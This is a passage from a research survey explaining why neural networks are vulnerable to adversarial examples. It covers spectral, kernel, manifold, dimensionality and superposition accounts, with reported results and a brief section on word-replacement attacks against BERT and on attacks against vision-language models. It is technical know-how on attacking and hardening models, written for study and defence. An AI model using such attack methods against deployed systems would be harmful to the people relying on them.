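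Roth and colleagues had found that a similar penalty on all the layers barely changed the Jacobian or the robustness of their CIFAR-10 network. One reason is that the product of the layers' largest singular values can greatly overstate the sensitivity of the whole network. Suppose one layer multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of the largest singular values is 9, but the two layers together multiply both directions by 0.3. As Johnson and Rim point out, the product equals the whole network's sensitivity only if the most sensitive directions of successive layers line up. The two studies also measured robustness differently, so a modest increase in average distance might barely have affected Roth and colleagues' accuracies.

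### What local smoothness leaves unexplained

These arguments apply close to an image, but adversarial training also changes a network's behaviour much further away, as the inversions beyond the training radius showed. Roth and colleagues tested how far the smoothing extends by adding noise to an input and counting how many hidden units did not switch on or off. Adversarial training made the units more stable around test images but had no effect around random points in pixel space. Adversarial training therefore does not smooth the network everywhere, yet Engstrom and colleagues started an inversion from random noise and still reached a recognisable image.

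Shared weights may be part of the explanation, because removing a dense mixture from a filter removes it for every input, not just those near training images. But Allen-Zhu and Li's guarantee covers only small perturbations of inputs from the training distribution. Their model also has essentially one mixture direction, so a perturbation along it moves many units together. This can explain how a label is reversed, but not how a small perturbation makes an ordinary network's entire representation match that of an arbitrary target image.

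Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks are largest along the edges in an image, while those of ordinary networks are largest in flat areas. Smoothness does not explain this difference. They trained another Swin transformer to align its gradients with image edges, without penalising their size. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, more than 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. This training may also have shrunk the gradients, but the result suggests that robustness depends on the direction of a network's sensitivity as well as the amount.

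## Theory of the spectrum: why non-robust directions exist

Adversarial training reduces a network's sensitivity, whereas ordinary training leaves it very sensitive along certain directions, possibly because those directions help to predict the label. The spectral account adds that if the directions in the data, or the functions that a network learns, are ranked by the eigenvalues of a suitable matrix, the robust ones should come near the top, with many useful but fragile ones further down.

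### Learning from features that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features carry real information by building new training sets, two of which look mislabelled to a person. To make these two, they chose a target class for each training image and searched for a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then gave the altered image the target's label, so a picture that still looks like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

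| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. With random targets, an image's visible content is unrelated to its label, so nearly all the useful signal must come from the perturbations. Some of that signal could still be robust, because a perturbation can shift robust features slightly towards the target class. In a response to the paper, Gabriel Goh found that this leakage can account for a small amount of the accuracy.

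Leakage is a much less likely explanation when the original class determines the target. If every dog image is labeled "cat", a network that relies on visible shapes will classify real dogs as cats and score below chance. The 43.7% accuracy therefore shows that networks learn fragile features even when robust ones predict the training labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust features. For each training image, they started with an unrelated image and adjusted it until its representation in an adversarially trained network closely matched the training image's, then gave it the training image's label. Ordinary training on this set produced a partly robust network. When they built the set using an ordinary network's representations instead, training on it produced almost no robustness.

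Training on the filtered set improves robustness only slightly at the usual attack radii. In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on this set and measured 9.63% accuracy under PGD at ℓ2 radius 0.5, compared with 0.39% for the same architecture after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 54.61% after adversarial training. At ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the network trained on the filtered set scored only 1.30%.

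If different networks learn the same fragile features, an adversarial example for one should often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a mislabelled dataset they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this dataset. But fragile features do not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer between networks, and a new network cannot learn to classify from them.

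### An example with two directions

Two directions are enough to show how a good predictor can be fragile. Suppose the data have two classes, and x₁ and x₂ follow independent normal distributions within each class.

| | Class means | Standard deviation | Mean ÷ standard deviation | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | ±2 | 1 | 2 | 97.7% |
| Direction 2 | ±0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | over 99.999% |

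Direction 2 is the better predictor because accuracy depends on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. But resistance to attack depends on the mean itself, and an attacker only has to move x₂ by 0.1 to reach the midpoint between the classes.

The most accurate linear classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. The weights are 2/1² = 2 and 0.1/0.02² = 250. A typical point, at the class mean (2, 0.1), lies at a distance from the boundary of

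(2 · 2 + 250 · 0.1) / √(2² + 250²) ≈ 0.12

A classifier that uses only direction 1 puts the same point at a distance of 2, but its accuracy is about 97.7%. Under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.2, its accuracy falls only to 96.4%, while the more accurate classifier gets almost every point wrong.

Adversarial training does not have to discard direction 2 completely. Ilyas and colleagues analysed Gaussian classes like these and found that training against ℓ2 attacks has the same effect as increasing the variance. It replaces each variance σ² with

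σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ becomes smaller as the attack radius grows. With λ = 10, the variances become 1.19 and 0.107, and the weights become 1.68 and 0.94. The typical point is now 1.79 from the boundary, and clean accuracy is 98.0%. The formula comes from a relaxed version of the problem that is accurate only in high dimensions, so these figures are illustrative.

The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector. In this example, the cosine between the gradient and the line joining the class means rises from 0.06 to 0.90, so following the gradient now leads towards the other class instead of along a barely visible direction. This is a simple counterpart of the image-like gradients found in robust networks.

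Direction 1 has far more variance than direction 2, as the spectral account predicts, but this ordering depends on the attacker's norm. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) describes an example by Tsipras and colleagues in which one feature, x₀, equals the label, +1 or −1, 90% of the time. The other d features are weak, with class means ±10/√d and variance 1. If d is 10,000, each weak feature alone is right 54% of the time, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every feature by 0.2 reverses the sign of every weak feature's mean, but only changes x₀ from 1 to 0.8.

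Here the fragile direction has the most variance. The sum of the weak features divided by √d has class means of ±10, so an ℓ2 attacker would need a perturbation of length 10 to move an input from a class mean to the midpoint. The ℓ∞ attack succeeds because it changes all 10,000 features, which gives it an ℓ2 length of 20. A high-variance direction can therefore be robust to ℓ2 attacks and still be vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks.

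### Robust features from a graph of the data

In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) asked which functions of the data can be robust, without using the labels. To rule out constant functions, they required each function's values v₁, …, vₙ on the n data points to have mean zero and squares that sum to one.

They connect every pair of points closer than a threshold T, which gives a graph. The graph's Laplacian L is a matrix with each point's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each connected pair. For any set of values v,

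vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over connected pairs

Eigenvectors of L with small eigenvalues therefore change little between neighbouring points. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero and belongs to the constant function, so Garg and colleagues use the second eigenvector as their robust feature, and later ones if they need more features. The "top" of this spectrum consists of the smallest eigenvalues.

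If every data point moves by at most ε, the length of the change in the vector of feature values, ignoring a change of sign, is at most

2√2 · √( (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻) )

The plus and minus signs mark eigenvalues of the graphs with thresholds T + 2ε and T − 2ε. Suppose the data form two clusters, with points at most 4ε apart within a cluster and at least 10ε apart between clusters. With T = 6ε, no edge joins the clusters in any of the three graphs, so λ₂⁺ and λ₂⁻ are both zero. The feature takes one value on each cluster, and no allowed perturbation changes it.

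Garg and colleagues also proved a limit on every other function. Suppose that some function changes by at most δ when the points move by up to ε. The spectral feature with threshold 2ε/3 then changes by at most

δ · √( 8(d + 1) / (λ₃ − λ₂) )

when the points move by up to ε/6. Here d is the largest number of neighbours that any point has within ε, and the eigenvalues come from the graph with threshold ε/3. If the spectral feature changes by more than this, no function can be as robust as δ.

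This limit needs a very dense dataset. On CIFAR-10, the gap noted earlier between classes splits the graph into at least ten disconnected pieces at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Any graph with three or more pieces has λ₂ = λ₃ = 0, which makes the bound infinite. For this reason, Garg and colleagues describe the result as mainly theoretical.

They checked whether the first bound is related to robustness in practice, using 45 small datasets, one for each pair of MNIST digits. They compared the bound with the error of an adversarially trained network under ℓ2 attacks of size 1, and the correlation was 0.52 after they removed one outlier. The geometry of the data appears to explain some of the variation in robustness between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

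A robust feature can also exist where ordinary training struggles to find one. Suppose two classes lie on concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, so if we connect points that are closer than a suitable threshold, all the sampled points on the inner sphere are connected and those on the outer sphere are isolated. Garg and colleagues proved that features built from these connections separate the classes almost perfectly, even under attack. In earlier experiments, robust networks had been extremely difficult to train on this problem.

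### Features of the neural tangent kernel

The Laplacian depends only on the data. To study the features of a particular architecture, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used a different matrix. The neural tangent kernel of a network f with weights w is

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′)

It measures how much a small training step on image x′ changes the output for image x. The kernel normally changes during training, but it stays constant in an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights and a very small learning rate. With squared loss, the output of the trained network is then

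f(x) = Θ(x, X)ᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y

where X is the set of n training images and Y their labels. Θ(X, X) is an n × n matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ. Tsilivis and Kempe split the output into a sum of n functions, one for each eigenvector, and treat each as a feature:

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (1/λᵢ) Θ(x, X)ᵀ vᵢ vᵢᵀ Y

After training for time t with learning rate η, the network has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ηλᵢt) of feature i, where λᵢ is the feature's eigenvalue. If one feature has eigenvalue 10 and another has 0.1, the network has learned less than 5% of the second when it has learned 99% of the first.

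Tsilivis and Kempe calculated these features for several architectures on MNIST and on the cars and aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. They measured each feature's accuracy as a classifier on clean images and under a single-step FGSM attack. Features with large eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some had a recognisable meaning, such as an image's dominant colour or its horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label well but failed under attack, and their gradients looked random. An ordinary network therefore tends to learn its robust features first and non-robust ones later.

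The factor 1/λᵢ helps explain the pattern because it magnifies any change in the kernel that a perturbation causes. Singh and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far a perturbation can move each kernel feature, and the bound is tighter for features at the top of the spectrum. This supports the claim that the top features are robust, but an upper bound does not prove that the lower ones are fragile.

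Tsilivis and Kempe tried to build a robust classifier by keeping only the top features, which they counted as robust, but they could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness. Their test for individual features was lenient, since a feature passed if the attack left its accuracy clearly above zero. Such a feature can still be wrong on most attacked images.

They also checked that the kernel describes real networks of finite width by calculating adversarial examples from the kernel alone, without a trained network's weights. These examples reduced the accuracy of wide two-layer networks about as much as direct attacks did, and to zero by the end of training. The networks were trained with small learning rates, which kept them close to the infinite-width theory. Cagnetta and colleagues note that it is still an open question how relevant the theory is to practical networks, whose kernels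 change rapidly early in training.

Tsilivis and Kempe tracked how the kernel of a deep convolutional network changed during training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 altered the kernel's eigenvectors more than ordinary training did, but the kernel settled much earlier and remained orders of magnitude smaller than under ordinary training. The top 20 eigenvalues also made up a larger share of the sum of squared eigenvalues. This concentration is consistent with the claim that robust networks have low effective dimensionality, but only for the kernel's spectrum, and the experiment did not test causation. Part of the difference may come from the images, because they computed each kernel on the current training batch, which contained perturbed images only in the adversarial case.

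### Selecting directions in the representation

Singh and colleagues applied a similar idea to finished networks, using the representation before the final classifier. Let Σ be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the training images, where φ(x) is the representation. This is the covariance matrix without the usual subtraction of the mean. Let uᵢ and λᵢ be its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and β_c the classifier's weights for class c. They give each direction the score

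λᵢ (β_c · uᵢ)²

A direction is therefore robust only if it has a large variance and the classifier uses it to recognise the class. Singh and colleagues make the same point about the order of learning in a model with fixed features and squared loss. Gradient descent learns the high-variance directions first, but those directions are robust only if they align with the signal that determines the label.

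The score comes from a lower bound on how well the selected directions predict the class under the worst ℓ2 attack of radius Δ:

Σᵢ λᵢ (β_c · uᵢ)² − LΔ‖β_c‖ √(σ² + β_cᵀΣβ_c)

The sum covers only the selected directions, L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole representation, and σ² is an upper limit on the label noise. The second term, which represents the attack, is the same whichever directions we select, so maximising the bound just selects the most useful directions. Singh and colleagues prove that the score also measures how informative a direction is on clean data. The theory does not show that a low-scoring direction is more sensitive to the image than a high-scoring one.

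The experiments kept the ten highest-scoring directions for each CIFAR-10 class and removed the rest from the classifier's weights. The table gives results for ResNet-18 under PGD attacks.

| Training | Clean, before → after | ℓ∞ 8/255, before → after | ℓ2 0.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.28% → 88.53% | 1.02% → 4.35% | 0.39% → 9.73% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% | 54.61% → 55.03% |
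| Adversarial (TRADES, which penalises changes in the output) | 81.22% → 80.68% | 51.93% → 53.50% | 59.87% → 61.27% |

The gains were also small under AutoAttack, where one of the stronger networks on RobustBench improved from 59.53% to 60.72%. Applying the procedure one layer earlier in the PGD-trained ResNet-18 reduced robust accuracy from 42.20% to 36.06%.

This experiment tests whether low dimension causes robustness by changing the number of directions the classifier can use. Removing directions from an ordinary network's last layer left it far less robust than an adversarially trained network, so the remaining directions must still respond strongly to small changes in the image.

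### When adversarial training can help

If robustness varies between directions, adversarial training can help by changing how much the classifier relies on each. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, worked out when this happens for linear classifiers. The inputs x in their model are Gaussian, with d coordinates that fall into blocks. Each block has its own variance, its own importance for the label and its own vulnerability to attack. A fixed vector θ₀ determines the labels, apart from noise, and the learner estimates it from n examples. Training minimises the average of

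g( y θ·x/√d − ε√(θᵀDθ)/√d )

plus a penalty on the size of θ. Here g is a decreasing loss function, ε is the training radius, and the matrix D sets how strongly training defends each direction. Tanner and colleagues derived exact formulas for the error when n and d are both very large and the ratio n/d is fixed. They split the error under attack into the ordinary error and a "boundary error", the share of correctly classified points that an attacker can push across the boundary.

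With only one block, the effect of adversarial training on both the clean error and the error under attack shrinks at least as fast as d/n, so it brings no benefit when data are plentiful. When all directions are equally variable and equally vulnerable, the attack term can change the length of θ but, by symmetry, does not turn it away from θ₀, and the length does not affect a linear classifier's decisions.

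When the features form a robust block and a fragile block, the choice of defence matters even with unlimited data. Defending the fragile block more strongly lowers the boundary error but raises the clean error, and whether the total error falls depends on the attack. Uniform defence worked well in the model because it mostly affects the fragile features, which have smaller margins. It was also effective on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images). So was a defence with strength inversely proportional to each direction's variance, which supports the link between low variance and fragility.

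The trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from directions that help to predict the label. When an attack concentrates on directions unrelated to the label, strong enough adversarial training removes the boundary error completely without reducing accuracy. In the model, low-dimensional data is not necessarily safe, because when the variances follow a power law, a steeper spectrum has a lower effective dimensionality but a larger share of non-robust features.

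### Top, middle or bottom?

Other studies locate the vulnerability in different parts of the spectrum. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) analysed the principal components of the training images, which are the eigenvectors of the pixels' covariance matrix. Mouton measured each image's distance to the decision boundary using only the top three to eight components. Across eight groups of networks, this distance had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with test accuracy, compared with 0.19 for the distance measured using every direction. The top components were therefore the most useful for predicting accuracy on new images, but the middle components contributed most to adversarial perturbations.

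A linear classifier shows how fragility could peak in the middle. Suppose that gradient descent starts from zero weights and minimises the squared loss. After training time t, the weight on a principal component with variance λ is

(μ/λ)(1 − exp(−λt))

where μ is the average of the label times the component. Give three components the same correlation with the label, 0.3, so that μ = 0.3√λ, and stop training at t = 1.

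| Variance λ | Fraction learned | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.03 |

An ℓ2 attack moves the image in proportion to the weights, so it acts mostly along the middle component, which has the largest weight. The top component needs only a small weight because its values are large, and the bottom one has a small weight because training has barely begun to use it. Longer training shifts the largest weight towards lower-variance components, until the classifier resembles the one in the two-direction example. Mouton's networks are not linear, so this is only a possible explanation.

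In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) examine a different spectrum, that of the weight matrices. They found that attacks on models that answer questions about images tend to shift internal activations towards the bottom singular directions of these matrices, the directions that each layer shrinks most. They interpret this as a loss of information about the image. This mechanism differs from the misleading but predictive features of Ilyas and colleagues.

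These results do not contradict one another directly, because each study ranks something different.

| Study | Matrix | What a large eigenvalue or singular value means | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Laplacian of a graph of the data | The feature differs between neighbouring points | Robust features have small eigenvalues |
| Tsilivis and Kempe | Neural tangent kernel on the training images | The network learns the feature quickly | Robust features have large eigenvalues |
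| Singh and colleagues | Covariance of the last hidden layer | Activations vary widely along the direction | Selection needs both variance and use by the classifier |
| Mouton | Covariance of the pixels | Images vary widely along the direction | Perturbations use mostly the middle components |
| Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues | Weights of one layer | The layer amplifies the direction | Attacks shift activations towards the bottom |

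Variance and kernel eigenvalues are equivalent for a linear model f(x) = w·x. The model's gradient with respect to the weights is x, so the kernel is x·x′. If the data have mean zero, the kernel's nonzero eigenvalues are n times those of the pixels' covariance matrix, and each kernel feature uses exactly one principal component. In a deep network, the kernel also depends on the architecture and the current weights, so a kernel feature need not correspond to any single direction in pixel space.

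A weight matrix's singular values contain no information about the data. If activations have variance 100 along a singular direction and the layer multiplies that direction by 0.01, the variance after the layer is 0.01. So the same direction can be at the top of the incoming activations' spectrum and at the bottom of the weights' spectrum. Comparing the two findings would require measuring both spectra and the perturbations in the same network.

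Layers can rescale directions, which also limits what we can learn by counting dimensions. Suppose a hidden layer turns the two-direction data into the activations 2x₁ and 250x₂, which the best linear classifier adds together. The participation ratio barely changes, from about 1.00 for the inputs to about 1.01 for the activations, but the robust direction supplies more than 99% of the variance in the inputs, while the fragile one supplies 97% of the variance in the activations.

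## Theory and toy models of dimension: unused input directions and overlapping features

The fragile directions in the spectral theories help to predict the label. An attacker can also use directions in which the training images do not vary at all, because nothing in ordinary training controls how the network responds there. On this account, networks are vulnerable because they respond to too many input directions. On another account, superposition, they are vulnerable because they have too few internal dimensions, which forces their features to overlap. The first account seems to imply that removing dimensions would make networks more robust, while the second seems to imply that adding them would.

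### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse a network with m hidden units:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x)

Each input has D coordinates, but the training inputs all lie in a linear subspace that leaves ℓ directions unused. Gradient descent updates wᵢ by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the part of wᵢ orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random initial value. This part has no effect on the training loss because its dot product with every training input is zero.

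Under standard initialization, each entry of wᵢ starts with variance 1/D. Melamed and colleagues fix the output weights uᵢ at +1/√m or −1/√m and train only the hidden layer. If k hidden units are active for an input, the output's gradient in the unused directions has, with high probability, a length of at least

√( kℓ / (2mD) )

On CIFAR-10, 216 principal components account for 95% of the variance. If the images lay exactly in those 216 dimensions, ℓ would be 2,856. With half the hidden units active, the bound would be about 0.48.

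A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, so they also construct one from the unused parts of the weights. It changes the decision and has a length of at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(D/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current decision. Apart from its sign, the direction of the perturbation is the same for every input. Training effectively stops once the outputs reach about log²D, while an input whose coordinates are around 1 has length √D. For large D, the perturbation is therefore short compared with the inputs closest to the boundary.

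The data's dimension affects the bound only through the factor √(D/ℓ). This factor is 1.41 if the data fill half of the input's dimensions and 1.04 if they fill 216 of 3,072, so reducing the data's dimension further would hardly change the bound. The proof also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²D), which limits the network to eight hidden units in the CIFAR-10 example. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

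The theorem suggests two remedies. The first is to start with smaller weights. If their initial standard deviation is β, the gradient in the unused directions is at most β√(2kℓ/m). Reducing β from 1/√D to 1/(D√2) limits the gradient to 1/√D, so an attack in those directions would need to be roughly as long as the input.

The second remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training on the data never restores the unused part, so after T steps with learning rate η and decay λ, it is (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times its original size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 0.7% of it remains after 100,000 steps.

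Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits reduced to 32 principal components. The smaller weights made unrestricted attacks and attacks in the unused directions harder, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data's subspace.

### The gap between pixels and data

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that this vulnerability disappears if training continues long enough. With the logistic loss, the weights keep growing, so their fixed initial part becomes negligible and their direction converges to that of a weighted sum of the training inputs.

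They propose a cause that remains after training converges. In their model, the data form clusters around points in a d-dimensional subspace, and each cluster also has its own small random offset in all D dimensions, shared by every input in the cluster. The offset helps identify the cluster, so the network learns weights that respond to it. These offsets resemble the low-variance but predictive directions of the spectral theories. On clean data the weights act like constants added to each hidden unit, but an attacker can change their effect.

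Haldar and colleagues proved upper bounds on the smallest successful attack outside the subspace. As D grows and d stays fixed, the bound on its ℓ2 length falls and then levels off, while the bound on its ℓ∞ size falls towards zero. Part of the difference comes from the norms, because spreading a fixed ℓ2 length evenly over four times as many pixels halves the change to each one.

To test the effect of extra dimensions, they added a plain grey border to MNIST digits, which increased the number of pixels without adding information. Networks trained on the larger images were easier to attack. In a second experiment, they trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches at three resolutions. From 64 to 320 pixels per side, the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, but the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed at about 30. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy,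 but those trained at higher resolution were less robust at the same ℓ∞ radius. The attack was also stronger when measured in ℓ2, because that radius allows an ℓ2 change five times as large at 320 pixels as at 64.

In simulations, weight decay and smaller initial weights improved robustness only slightly. Haldar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that adversarial training works better because the allowed perturbations extend in all D directions, leaving none unused.

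Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, studied resolution on a larger scale. They trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds and food and on AI-generated images, each reduced to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. The networks covered four architectures and were defended by adversarial training, by one of two methods that clean the image before classification, or not at all. For each network, they found the mean squared change per input value that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

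This threshold generally fell as resolution rose. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed pictures, it fell from 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at 400. But the ℓ2 length of the change rose from about 1.7 to 4.6, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Distances between images also grow with resolution, by a factor of about 6 if the pictures are simply enlarged, so the attacks became smaller relative to those distances.

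The number of network inputs cannot be the only cause. One of the architectures used a CLIP encoder, which resizes every image to 224 × 224 and so always processes the same number of values. Its threshold on the seed pictures still fell tenfold.

According to some theories, high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples inevitable because most points in such a space lie close to the boundary of any large region. This argument requires each class to be spread widely over the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class's images and found that it shrank at least exponentially with the number of input values, so the assumption appears to fail. The volume that the images occupy can differ greatly from the volume of inputs that a network accepts as the class. The estimates are also rough, because the researchers had to add altered copies of images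 to bring each class to at least 30,000. It remains unclear whether geometry or network architecture explains the effect of resolution.

### The dimpled manifold model

Natural images do not lie in a flat subspace. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a similar account for a curved manifold in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In their model, the decision boundary moves close to the manifold early in training, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold let the network separate neighbouring images without bending the boundary sharply, but they also let a short step off the manifold cross the boundary.

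In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, which lengthens the route off the manifold. The shortest attack then moves more along the manifold, so the perturbation starts to resemble the target class. This would explain why robust networks have image-like gradients.

The model also offers another explanation for the results Ilyas and colleagues got with mislabelled training sets. Each altered image lies just across the first network's boundary and is labelled with the class on that side. A new network that fits these images ends up with a boundary close to the original one, so it classifies unaltered images correctly.

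Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then stopped falling. They also approximated the manifold of natural images with an autoencoder and compared ℓ2 attacks with random directions. The first two columns of the table below give the length of a vector divided by the length of its part along the manifold.

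| Dataset | Random direction | Attack | Length of an attack confined to the manifold, relative to an unrestricted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

Attacks confined to the manifold had to be about four to six times as long as unconfined ones. But a random direction is mostly perpendicular to a manifold with few dimensions, so confining an attack would lengthen it by roughly the factor in the first column even if the network's gradient pointed in a random direction. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where attacks pointed further off the manifold than chance would predict.

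These measurements are therefore weaker evidence that networks are especially sensitive off the manifold than the results of Srinivas and colleagues, who compared networks' responses to noise on and off it. Shamir and colleagues also do not explain why attacks transfer between networks even though the networks' dimples need not match.

### Why vision and language models respond differently

Adversarial training improves robustness less in encoder language models such as BERT than in image classifiers, but with little or no loss of accuracy. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the intrinsic dimension of each layer's activations. It relies on a conjecture that training with off-manifold adversarial examples improves robustness, while training with on-manifold ones improves accuracy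 on clean data.

*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, divided the estimated intrinsic dimension of each layer by its number of units. When this ratio is low, more directions point off the manifold, so a perturbation is more likely to leave it. The ratio was lowest in the early layers of image classifiers and of text-generating decoder models such as LLaMA 2. In BERT and the similar model RoBERTa, it was lowest in the last layers. Adversarial training usually perturbs the input or the first layer, so it would produce mostly off-manifold examples in image classifiers and mostly on-manifold ones in BERT.

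If this is right, BERT should become more robust when training perturbs its last layer instead of its first. The table shows BERT's accuracy on three text-classification datasets. Accuracy under attack is averaged over three word-replacement attacks. The first-layer method is FreeLB++, an existing form of adversarial training.

| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | First layer perturbed, clean | First layer perturbed, attacked | Last layer perturbed, clean | Last layer perturbed, attacked |
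|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.5% | 34.2% | 95.1% | 47.1% | 94.6% | 73.5% |
| IMDB | 92.2% | 8.7% | 93.2% | 32.6% | 92.2% | 67.4% |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 8.0% | 95.6% | 10.6% | 97.0% | 75.9% |

Perturbing several of BERT's layers one at a time also gave greater robustness on Yelp at deeper layers. Measuring dimension was therefore useful for choosing a layer to perturb. But the last-layer method froze the earlier layers and trained only the classifier on top, so robustness rose without any change in the representation's dimension. The experiment did not test whether lowering the dimension makes a network more robust. The layers also differ in more than dimension, since a perturbation in the last layer acts directly on the classifier.

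### Superposition in a toy model

Interpretability researchers often describe a layer's activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. If there are more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly changes the measured strength of others. This arrangement, called superposition, works well when few features are active at once.

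An attacker can make the small effects of overlap add up. Suppose a feature's direction has an inner product of 0.05 with the directions of 400 others, and the attacker can change the strength of every feature by 0.05. The first feature's measured strength changes by 0.05 from its own change and by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 from its overlap with the others, for a total of 1.05. The dense mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory add up in a similar way.

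Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this mechanism in a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. A network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units, h = Wx, and tries to reconstruct them as

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each input feature is zero with probability S. When S is high, two features are rarely active together, and the network stores more features. Each stored feature has a column of W with length close to 1, so the sum of the squared entries of W is approximately the number of stored features.

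Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, with each feature's chance of being active ranging from 100% down to 10%. They then searched for perturbations with 10% of the average input's ℓ2 length that increased the reconstruction error. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. Changing this chance also changes the test inputs, but they argue that sparser inputs should make attacks harder, which would hide part of the effect.

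Vulnerability dropped sharply at one point in the series, where the features formed antipodal pairs, meaning that two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. Vulnerability therefore does not depend only on the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the drop. One possible reason is that each feature overlaps with only one other, so an attacker cannot combine small effects from many features.

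They also tested causation in the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one example, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often less vulnerable than their number of features would predict, which again suggests that how the features are arranged matters.

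### Overlap in image classifiers

No one knows the full set of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each image. The activations came from ImageNet ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had trained at ℓ2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

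Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, and they know of no other explanation. But activations that vary along fewer directions, or that contain less detail, should also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not their features overlap. Their other result is also indirect. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, PGD attacks raised the average number of active dictionary directions from 126 to 351, while single-step attacks raised it only to 128. They could not change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness.

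*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies overlap between classes in a toy task where it can be measured directly. Each input contains several numbers for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and then calculates a score for each class. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

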